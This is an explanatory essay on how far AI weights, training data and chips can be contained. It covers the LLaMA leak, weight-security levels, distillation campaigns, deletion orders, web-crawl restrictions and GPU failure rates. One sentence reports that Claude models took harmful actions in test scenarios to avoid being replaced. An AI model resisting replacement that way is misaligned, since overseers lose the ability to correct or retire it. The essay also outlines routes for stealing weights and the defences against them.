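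Meta lost control of its LLaMA weights in 2023. In February it announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people downloading a file pass pieces of it to each other, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, but the notices did little to stop the spread. By the middle of March, a programmer named Georgi Gerganov had the smallest LLaMA running on a laptop, and a team at Stanford had trained it to follow instructions. Meta let nearly anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

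Withdrawing weights quickly can also fail to contain them. In April 2024, a Microsoft team released a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, saying it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Users who had already downloaded the weights put them back online.

A government could go further than Meta or Microsoft did by banning possession of a model and ordering Hugging Face and similar sites to remove it. Removal would keep the model from casual users, but Alibaba runs its own large model-sharing site in China, and a terabyte of weights fits on a pocket-sized drive. Proposals to limit open release can therefore have much effect only on models that nobody has published yet.

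### Who holds closed weights?

A closed model also exists in many copies, though its developer knows where they should be. If a company serves a model on 100,000 chips and each working copy takes 16, it has 6,250 copies in memory, besides those in storage. Some may be in other firms' data centres. Amazon and Google, for example, both run Claude in theirs for their cloud customers.

Model weights are harder to protect once a customer holds a copy. In January 2024 a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

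The standard work on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, an American research organisation. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. In a summary of the same name, Irregular, a co-author's security company, counts 38 distinct ways someone might steal weights.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
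|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

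Any attacker needs access to a machine that holds the weights in readable form, or to both the encrypted file and its key. They could gain this access by hacking, bribing or threatening an employee, exploiting a supplier's software, or physically entering a building. They then have to copy out about a terabyte before anyone notices and stops the transfer. Running a stolen frontier model also takes a rack of AI chips and engineers who can work out how its unpublished design fits together.

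Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping the weights on a small number of closely controlled systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. A company can also limit how fast data leaves those systems. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun doing this. The limit works because the text a model produces is tiny compared with its weights. A cluster that produces 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 0.4 megabytes a second. If the connection were limited to that rate, a thief would need all of it for 29 days to remove one terabyte, and customers would notice because they would stop getting answers.

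Nobody seems to have reached level 5. Nevo and colleagues thought it would take years of further investment, and the first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, was published only in May 2026. Reaching level 5 involves securing buildings, staff and the supply chain as well as computers, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* from the Institute for Security and Technology. A major government that made a determined effort could probably still steal the weights from most laboratories. The victim might never find out, because the government would have every reason to keep a valuable model to itself.

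Still, weights are easier to guard than methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a method is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass it on in a brief conversation. Weights can't be passed on that way, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. The record so far also suggests that weights can be kept secret. OpenAI has never published the weights of GPT-3, and six years later they do not seem to have leaked. But other groups soon trained and published models that were as good, so withholding the weights did not keep the ability scarce.

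### Copying without the file

A competitor can get part of a model's ability without having its weights. In distillation, someone sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to predict each token of the answers, as with any other training text. A developer that distils its own model can get better results by using the stronger model's probabilities for every possible token, which outsiders normally can't see.

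A Stanford team used this method in March 2023 to fine-tune LLaMA on 52,000 examples collected from an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600 in total. The resulting model followed instructions quite well but contained no more knowledge than LLaMA.

In 2026 American laboratories reported distillation on a much larger scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some requests were for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

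The accusations grew over the year. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported that Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges between late April and early June. By September, Anthropic had raised its count to more than 151 million between May and July, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies. The same month, the NSA and other American agencies accused six Chinese firms, and Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against Moonshot.

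These figures come from the companies that lost business, and Anthropic has also lobbied for the limits on chip exports, which it says distillation undermines. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI firm SenseTime, told the Global Times that the charges were meant to hold China back and that the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He is right that the technique is common, as Anthropic agrees, but that does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

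It is much less clear how far distillation explains the short lag of open models. Anthropic thinks that Chinese progress depends on it "in significant part", but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure this. A rough calculation suggests that the student model still needs its own text, chips and engineers to learn most of what it knows. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 per cent of the text in the K2 flagship's main training run. Even 151 million exchanges would be only 2 per cent. The borrowed answers probably help most in the later stages of training, where a small amount of very good material has a large effect.

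A limit on outgoing data does nothing against distillation, which trains a model on the answers the company sells. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns, such as tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts. This raises the cost of copying, but one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced them as Anthropic banned them. A company could stop distillation completely only by keeping the model away from outside customers. Even then, people could train on answers they had already collected.

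### Do weights wear out?

Model weights can be lost as the devices that store them age. Hard drives often fail within a decade, and a flash drive left without power can lose its contents in a few years. Makers of magnetic tape promise about 30 years under good conditions. The film in GitHub's Arctic vault should last much longer. Each reel holds about 113 gigabytes, so a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight would need nine reels.

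Upkeep makes an enormous difference. Suppose an archive keeps three copies on separate drives, and each drive has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any year. If someone replaces failed drives at the end of each year, the archive loses the model only when all three fail in the same year:

0.05³ = 0.000125

Over 50 years, that adds up to a risk of about 0.6 per cent. If nobody replaces anything, the chance that a particular drive still works after 50 years is 0.95^50, or about 0.077, and the chance that at least one of the three does is

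1 − (1 − 0.077)³ ≈ 0.21

The second figure is too optimistic because real drives fail more often as they age, and both figures hold only if no single fire can destroy all the copies. But upkeep only requires buying a few drives every several years, so weights would be lost only if everyone who holds a copy stopped maintaining it.

Developers retire models long before storing them becomes a problem. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite protests from users who had grown attached to it. Users lost access, but there is no sign that OpenAI deleted the weights. Companies sometimes publish retired models, as Elon Musk's xAI did with Grok 2.5 in 2025, and nobody can withhold the weights once they are public.

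In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some users value particular old models, researchers can learn from them, and the models themselves might have interests that matter morally. Claude models had also taken harmful actions in test scenarios to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic hoped the promise would make such behaviour less likely. The promise is cheap to keep, since storing a terabyte costs a few hundred dollars a year at ordinary cloud prices. Anthropic's published principles for Claude make an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights.

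### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have imposed that requirement on other companies. Everalbum, a photo-storage firm, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without properly asking them. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, made it delete the resulting models as well as the pictures. Lawyers call this "algorithmic disgorgement", after the practice of making wrongdoers give up illegal profits. In 2022 the FTC did the same to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial-recognition models and tell its suppliers to delete theirs.

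European data-protection authorities have said they could order the deletion of a model in a serious case. Copyright owners have also asked for deletion. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, it asked the court to destroy every GPT model trained on its articles. But when Anthropic settled with a group of authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, it agreed to destroy its pirated copies of their books and kept the models. A judge might well hesitate to destroy a model that was expensive to train and that millions of people use.

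The FTC's orders covered small, specialised models, each with a known owner who had a lot to lose by lying. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. An inspector would find it hard to check such a statement, because a matching hash can prove that a copy exists but no test can rule out others. A model distilled from the original would also survive unless the order covered it. Deletion can therefore realistically recall a closed model only while the owner cooperates and nobody else has taken a copy.

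### Old weights and the machines that run them

Hugging Face reports that interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average. The model becomes obsolete but does not decay, although its knowledge does go out of date. For instance, a model from 2023 was not trained on the software libraries of 2026, though a user can partly fix this by giving it the documentation.

Old weights need a machine with enough memory to hold them. The K2 flagship needs at least six H200 chips, and the much larger Kimi K3 needs at least 20 at one byte per weight, or 10 at half a byte. In practice it takes more, because the chips must also hold the conversations in progress.

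A patient user could keep running a frontier-class model without AI chips, but a company that wanted thousands of copies working at once could not. To produce each token, a machine has to read all the active weights from memory. Raschka lists Ergo as having 55 billion active weights, or 55 gigabytes at one byte each. Eight H200s can together read about 38 terabytes a second, which allows up to 700 tokens a second for a single user. A large ordinary server without AI chips might read 400 gigabytes a second from its main memory and produce about seven tokens a second, roughly as fast as people read. If the machine had to read the weights from a portable drive, each token could take a minute.

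Smaller models need far less hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single gaming chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Developers achieved this by training new small models, so small models would stop catching up if training halted. Models that people have already downloaded would still run on any good gaming computer.

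## Does training data last, and can it be withheld?

People can run an old model without its training data, but they need trillions of words to train a new one. Most of those words come from public websites or books. Companies also collect private data, and models now write a large amount of training text.

| Kind of data | Example | Size | Who has copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | FineWeb, a filtered collection | 15 trillion tokens at release | Anyone who downloaded it |
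| Books and licensed archives | Anthropic's library | Millions of books | Publishers, libraries, pirate sites, some AI companies |
| Private data | User conversations, human ratings, expert-written tasks | Mostly unpublished | The company that collected it, and sometimes a supplier |
| Generated text | The K2 Team's synthetic text | Roughly 10 trillion tokens | Whoever generated it, and anyone they share it with |

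### What a web crawl keeps

Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has been collecting web pages since 2008 with a crawler, a program that automatically saves each page it visits and follows links to others. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that one two-week crawl collected 2.14 billion pages. The compressed pages would fit on five 20-terabyte hard drives, and the extracted text alone would fit on one.

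Most of this text is too poor or repetitive to train on, so developers filter it. For FineWeb, engineers at Hugging Face extracted the text, removed adult sites, kept pages that a program classified as English, and discarded low-quality pages and near-duplicates. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that 96 crawls yielded 15 trillion tokens, about as many as were used in the K2 flagship's main training run. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, or three large drives. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that a companion collection, FineWeb-2, has about 3 trillion more tokens in over 1,000 languages.

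Hugging Face also had Meta's Llama 3 score a sample of pages for educational value, then trained a small program, which needs little compute, to imitate those scores and select the best pages. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a strict cut-off kept 1.3 trillion tokens and a looser one kept 5.4 trillion. Models trained on the strict selection did better than those trained on any other open collection in Hugging Face's comparison.

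### Web pages vanish, but crawls keep them

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) measured how quickly web pages disappear. Pew took about 90,000 pages from each year between 2013 and 2023 and tried to open them in October 2023. A quarter were gone, including 38 per cent of those from 2013. Most of the missing pages were on websites that still worked. Pew counted a page as lost only if the server returned an error that clearly meant the page no longer existed, so it will have missed pages whose owners had replaced the content.

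These figures measure how many pages have disappeared from their original sites. Pew drew its sample from Common Crawl's archive, so Common Crawl had already saved all the missing pages. Deleting the original doesn't change the saved copy, so someone who trains a model on the 2013 crawl today gets the same text they would have gotten in 2014.

A dataset that contains only links has no such protection. LAION-5B, a collection for training image generators, is a list of 5.85 billion web addresses with captions. Anyone who uses it has to download the pictures from their original sites, and fewer of those pictures are still available each year.

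Even text survives only if somebody copied it in time. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (Internet Archive, 2026) checked Pew's pages against the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public archive of old web pages. The Wayback Machine had about half of the dead pages in the general sample, but only about 38 per cent of those from 2013. The rest of that sample survives in Common Crawl, but Pew could not count pages that no crawler visited.

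### Websites that turn crawlers away

A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay out. The file names crawlers and lists the pages each should avoid, but a crawler can ignore it.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, traced how these requests changed from 2016 to April 2024, using Wayback Machine copies of websites' robots.txt files and terms of service. They examined about 14,000 sites whose text appears in three widely used training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 were the largest sources and 10,000 were a random sample. They weighted sites by how much text each supplied, and counted a site's text as restricted if the site shut out the crawler of at least one major AI developer or web archive.

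The restricted share of the text in the three collections rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45 per cent. Terms of service were stricter, restricting 45 per cent of the text in C4, but most crawlers don't read them.

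The definition somewhat overstates how much text was closed off. Sites supplying 26 per cent of the text from C4's largest sources disallowed OpenAI's crawlers, but sites supplying only 13 per cent disallowed Common Crawl's. A developer could therefore still get much of the text that OpenAI's crawlers were not supposed to collect from Common Crawl instead.

Restrictions have continued to spread. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites kept adding AI crawlers to the lists of crawlers they block until at least May 2025. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6 per cent of the million most popular websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in the late summer of 2025, and 9.5 per cent blocked Common Crawl's. These percentages count sites rather than text, so they can't show whether the trend Longpre and colleagues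 found has sped up.

Some website owners now block AI crawlers instead of just asking them to stay away. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now admit only crawlers they have approved. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have backed a single robots.txt instruction for refusing AI training, but it is still a draft and compliance would be voluntary (NetNewsLedger, *Major AI companies back one website signal for rejecting model training*, 2026).

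Web archives are also losing access to news sites. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, counted 382 news sites that barred at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers in May, up from 241 in January, though part of the increase came from a wider search. The New York Times told reporters that it blocks the archive outright because AI companies could take its articles from the Wayback Machine (Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*). No publisher gave Deck and Tameez evidence that this had happened. The blocks make it more likely that no public copy will remain when one of these sites deletes an article.

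Publishers have also tried to recall old text, with less success than they have had in withholding new text. In November 2025 The Atlantic reported that Common Crawl's archives still contained articles whose publishers had asked for their removal. Common Crawl denied misleading the publishers. In June 2026 the trade group Digital Content Next demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' pages and remove protected material from its datasets (Southern, in *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*). Even if Common Crawl complied, Hugging Face hosts a mirror of its monthly crawls, and many companies have their own copies. If everyone who holds FineWeb deleted 7 per cent of it, the highest figure for any of the three collections as a whole, about 14 trillion tokens would remain. The deleted text would include a lot of good journalism, and models would know less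 about recent events, but developers could still train capable models.

### Books3, LAION-5B and Anthropic's library

Books3 was a collection of 196,640 pirated books that the programmer Shawn Presser put online in 2020 so that independent researchers could train models like OpenAI's. In August 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group had it removed from its main host. By then Meta had used Books3 to train LLaMA, and the research group EleutherAI had used it to train GPT-J. Both models are still easy to download. Companies that had already copied Books3, as Anthropic had in early 2021, kept it unless forced to delete it.

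LAION, a German non-profit, withdrew its LAION-5B dataset in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found that it included links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Eight months later, LAION published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on LAION data, stayed in use. When the company Runway took down the main copy of that model in August 2024, users uploaded other copies.

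The Anthropic case went furthest, because it ended with the company having to destroy files. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic built a library that included Books3, at least five million books downloaded from the pirate site Library Genesis and two million from Pirate Library Mirror. From 2024 it also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Engineers trained various models on selected parts of the library. The judge ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were lawful, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

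Under the settlement that followed, Anthropic must destroy the files from the two pirate sites, and all copies made from them, unless the law requires it to preserve them (Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026)). Courthouse News reported a deadline of 30 days after final judgment, which came in July 2026. Anthropic may have to keep some files longer as evidence, since about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have sued separately, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

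Anthropic did not have to delete its models. One author asked for this, but the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) rejected the request as beyond the scope of the agreement. Anthropic told the court that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. This is consistent with the earlier finding if the models trained on those books were never released. The statement does not cover Books3.

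Anthropic probably lost little useful text in the settlement. The company keeps its scans of purchased books, and the pirate libraries are still online. A library like this is also replaceable. The judge noted in the 2025 ruling that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books by spending more on staff writers, on engineers to improve bad examples, and on computing.

### The data that companies keep to themselves

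Private data is now probably the hardest kind of data to replace, because outsiders have never had a copy. It includes people's ratings of a model's answers, records of how customers use the model, tasks written by experts, and training environments, which are programs where a model can practise a job and have its work scored. For example, a training environment might imitate an online shop and check whether the model ordered the right item.

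This material has become expensive. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. At its average rate of about $85 an hour, that buys about 17,600 hours of work a day. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments.

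Tasks become less useful as models improve. DeepSeek's method scores each of 16 attempts at a task against the group's average, so if all succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that their latest model solves only sometimes. An old task would still be as useful for training a new model from scratch as it was for the first one. If restraint froze progress, a company's existing tasks would be enough to train another equally capable model. The environments are software, so they do need some upkeep.

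Conversations with users are easier to lose, because companies often delete them to protect privacy. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking ordinary users whether it could train on their chats. If they agree, it keeps their chats for up to five years; otherwise it normally deletes them within about 30 days. A newcomer can't easily buy a replacement for these records, since it would first need a product that millions of people want to use. Researchers have published some substitutes, such as WildChat, a set of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, but these are small and become outdated.

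A company can therefore withhold private data more successfully than web text or books, but doing so may only slow a competitor down. DeepSeek trained R1 without OpenAI's tasks, and a well-funded group could hire its own experts. Distillation also lets an outsider copy part of what a model learned from the private data.

### How far can models write their own data?

The cheapest way to generate training text is to have a model rewrite existing text. Moonshot tested this on encyclopedia-style material when it trained Kimi K2 in 2025. A model trained ten times on the original text answered 23.8 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 28.9 per cent for a model trained once on each of ten rewordings. Rewording can therefore extract more training value from a limited supply of good text, although it adds few new facts.

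Generated text seems to work best as a supplement to ordinary text. In 2025 Feiyang Kang and colleagues at Meta and Virginia Tech trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. Training only on reworded text was no faster than training on ordinary web text. But when one-third of the text was reworded and two-thirds was ordinary, models given plenty of data reached the same loss five to ten times faster. Textbook-style material written from scratch by a model did worse when used alone. The models trained were small, so the best mixture for a frontier model may differ.

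Training only on generated text also risks model collapse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the previous one. The output got worse, and unusual content disappeared first. Other researchers found that the decline largely stopped if each new model was also trained on the original human text. Old web crawls are useful for this because most of their pages predate ChatGPT, and nobody can now make another collection like them.

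Generated data can replace more of the human work when answers can be checked. A model can invent a programming problem, and software can test the solutions, so mistakes are less likely to enter the training data. In December 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had automatically created more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks for its V3.2 model. Training on these tasks made the model better at using software tools in tests it had not trained on. No program can check legal advice or a medical judgement as reliably, which is one reason developers still pay lawyers and doctors.

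A group that lost its private data could therefore use generated tasks to replace much of its mathematics and programming data, but less of its expert judgement and hardly any of its record of what users want. It would also need a good model to generate the tasks, and that model would have learned mostly from human writing.

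## How long would today's AI chips last if no more were made?

Ideas, code, weights and data can be copied onto a hard drive, but making another chip takes a factory. Chips also fail, so if the factories stopped, the world's supply of AI computing power would shrink. How long the remaining chips could support frontier training depends on how many exist now, how fast they fail and how many a training run needs.

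### How many chips there are

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which uses short, fairly imprecise numbers, by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A fuller Epoch AI estimate is that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to use in a data centre.

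The total has grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's chips alone were 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of everything sold by the end of 2025. Projecting the growth in sales forward gives a total of roughly 50 million by the end of 2026.

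Because sales grow so fast, most of the stock is new. If each year's sales are 2.5 times the previous year's, the last two years account for this share of all the computing power ever sold:

1 − 1/2.5² = 0.84

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total, but so few chips are old that this makes little difference. It is also hard to predict how long today's chips will last, because most have not been running long enough to wear out.

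### The argument about depreciation

Much of the public argument about how long AI chips last is about accounting. A company that buys equipment spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, a practice called depreciation. Chips that cost $60 billion reduce profits by $10 billion a year if the company assumes a life of six years, and by $20 billion a year if it assumes three. Assuming a longer life therefore makes a company look more profitable in the first few years.

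The largest cloud companies typically assume AI chips last four to six years, according to The Chip Letter, while sceptics think two to three is more realistic. Shine's *AI's US$400b problem* lists the investor Michael Burry among the sceptics and reports that Nvidia has publicly defended the longer estimates. It also quotes the financial analyst Gil Luria, who warned that chips lose 85 to 90 per cent of their market value within three to four years.

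Prices fall that fast because Nvidia and its rivals keep selling better chips. If nobody made new ones, the old ones would presumably become scarce and expensive, and their owners would have good reason to keep them running. A more careful measure of useful life has the same problem. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that developers kept training frontier models on a leading chip design for a median of 3.9 years after its release. They then moved to faster chips, usually while the old ones still worked. Both figures therefore measure how soon chips become obsolete rather than how soon they wear out.

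*The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, a CNN story, quotes experts who distinguish between how long AI chips work and how long they are worth using. One of them, DeStefano (2025), thought the chips would probably break down after five to ten years, although they are worth using for only three to five.

### How often AI chips fail

The shortest estimate of physical life comes from Shilov, who reported on the website Tom's Hardware that GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) in data centres may last only one to three years, according to an unnamed architect at Google. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced this claim to a post by an anonymous investor, who was apparently quoting an interview from a service that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour. The architect guessed that a heavily used chip would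 last three years at most but gave no failure counts, so the claim deserves little weight.

Meta published actual counts from training its Llama 3 model. The run used 16,384 H100 chips, and 3DTested reports that 419 unexpected failures interrupted it in 54 days. Meta blamed 148 of these on faulty GPUs and 72 on the GPUs' memory, or 220 in all. Scaled up to a full year, that gives

(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.09

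or about 9 per cent a year. Shine's article treats this as the rate at which chips fail, but Meta was counting interruptions. In a large training run all the chips work in step, so an error on one of them can stop the whole job. Engineers can often clear the error by resetting the chip or restarting the server, and then use the same chip again. One bad chip can also cause several interruptions before anyone removes it.

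The share of chips that failed permanently was therefore probably well below 9 per cent a year. New equipment also tends to fail more often in its first months, as hidden defects show up. Failures usually increase again when equipment gets old, but a 54-day run can't show when that would happen.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Shengkun Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a longer study, based on two and a half years of error records from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,056 A100 and H100 chips. Memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on an A100, the older design, though the H100's other critical hardware was more reliable. Cui and colleagues estimated that a larger system would need about 5 per cent spare capacity to cover failures. Like Meta, they mostly counted errors, so their results are better evidence of which parts cause errors than of how long a chip lasts.

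Operators report much longer lives. Goedecke mentions Google's statement that some of its chips were still in full use after eight years, and a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, also said in late 2025 that GPUs shipped six years earlier were still running. These companies benefit if chips seem durable, and none said how many chips had failed. Amazon could have kept every server while replacing many of the chips inside. But the statements do show that three years is not a physical limit.

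### What happened on Titan

The best long-term record of GPU survival comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. People have drawn opposite conclusions from it about how long GPUs last. Some quote a mean life of 2.8 years, while Goedecke points out that more than 95 per cent of the GPUs in the best-cooled positions survived for three years.

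A typical Titan GPU must have had a life expectancy well above 2.8 years. If GPUs had failed at a steady rate with that average, about two-thirds would have failed within three years:

1 − e^(−3/2.8) ≈ 0.66

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports far fewer failures. Of 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016, 4,220 (22 per cent) failed in one of the two main ways during the supercomputer's life.

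The low average probably comes from treating time in service as lifespan. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) covers over 100,000 years of combined operation by more than 30,000 GPUs, an average of a little over three years each. Those GPUs include the replacements Oak Ridge installed for many of the originals. A replacement installed in 2016 could serve for at most about three and a half years before Oak Ridge shut Titan down, however durable it was.

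Dividing 4,220 failures by 100,000 years of operation gives a loss of about 4 per cent a year. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because a few of the newer GPUs also failed and Oak Ridge may have removed some doubtful GPUs before they broke.

Goedecke's figure is more informative than the 2.8 years, but it makes the GPUs look more durable than they were. It covers only the coolest third of the machine and stops at three years, while Min and colleagues found that many failures came at around three and a half. Goedecke also gives six-year survival for the same third, which ranged from just over 60 per cent to over 90 per cent depending on a GPU's exact position. That equals a steady loss of roughly 2 to 9 per cent a year.

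*Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* (Wang, Oral and colleagues) attributes most of the failures to a defective resistor, a small and cheap part on the GPU's circuit board, rather than to normal ageing. Silver sulphide formed on the resistor and eventually broke the circuit. This could happen even when the GPU was idle, as long as current was flowing. Failures rose in late 2015, peaked in 2016 and ended in early 2017. Oak Ridge replaced GPUs to deal with the problem, which would be impossible if no more were made.

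Titan's GPUs were much simpler than an H100 and used less power, so modern chips may fail more often. Still, the evidence from Titan, Meta and the operators fits a failure rate of between 2 and 10 per cent a year for about the first six years. A rate of 30 per cent looks very pessimistic.

### How fast the stock would shrink

Suppose a fixed proportion of the surviving chips fails each year. The number left after t years is then

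S(t) = S₀e^(−dt)

where S₀ is the number at the start and d is the failure rate. At d = 0.09 the stock loses about 9 per cent of what remains each year, and at d = 0.3 it loses about 26 per cent. The average life of a chip is 1/d, which is about 11 years in the first case and 3.3 in the second.

Now take a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. This is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the number of chips needed is

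N = 10²⁷ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 320,000

The time until only N chips are left is

t = ln(S₀/N) / d

For the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, ln(20,000,000/320,000) is about 4.14. Dividing by 0.3 gives 14 years, and dividing by 0.09 gives 46 years. Other starting points give these results:

| Starting stock, in H100-equivalents | Years at d = 0.3 | Years at d = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
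| 50 million (rough projection for the world, end of 2026) | 17 | 56 |
| 20 million (the world, end of 2025) | 14 | 46 |
| 2 million (a tenth of the 2025 total) | 6 | 20 |
| 700,000 (one very large data centre) | 3 | 9 |

How long the chips last depends much more on the failure rate than on the size of the stock. An extra year of record sales raises the stock from 20 million to 50 million chips but adds only three years at the high failure rate and ten at the low one.

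Developers could also reduce the number of chips they need. Each time they halve it, they gain (ln 2)/d years, which is 2.3 years at the high failure rate and 7.7 at the low one. They could halve it by letting the run take six months instead of three, or by training with 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic assumed above. Better training methods would reduce the number further. A run the size of the K2 Team's flagship, at 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would need fewer than 700 chips for 90 days. Even at the high failure rate, the 2025 stock would take about 34 years to fall that low.

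### What could make the chips last longer or fail sooner

The formula's biggest weakness is its assumption that old chips fail no more often than new ones. Repeated heating and cooling strains the solder joints, and current slowly damages the tiny wires inside a chip. If the 2025 stock lost chips at the low rate for ten years and at the high rate after that, it would fall to 320,000 after about 21 years instead of 46. Nobody has run a modern AI chip for two decades, so the longer figures in the table are extrapolations.

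A shared defect could also disable a large part of the stock. Nvidia's chips supply over 66 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and many of them use the same few designs. If one of those designs had a fault like the one in the resistor on Titan's boards, it might go unnoticed for several years and then affect millions of chips within a short time.

Technicians could repair some faults by replacing a bad resistor, fan or power supply, and they could take working GPUs out of broken servers. Memory is harder to repair because an H100's memory is in the same package as its processor. The chip can switch from damaged sections of memory to spare ones, but once the spares run out, a repair shop would need specialised equipment and new memory to save it. Data centres also need network switches, pumps and ordinary processors, so how long they could keep running would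 depend heavily on whether production stopped only for AI chips or for other electronics too.

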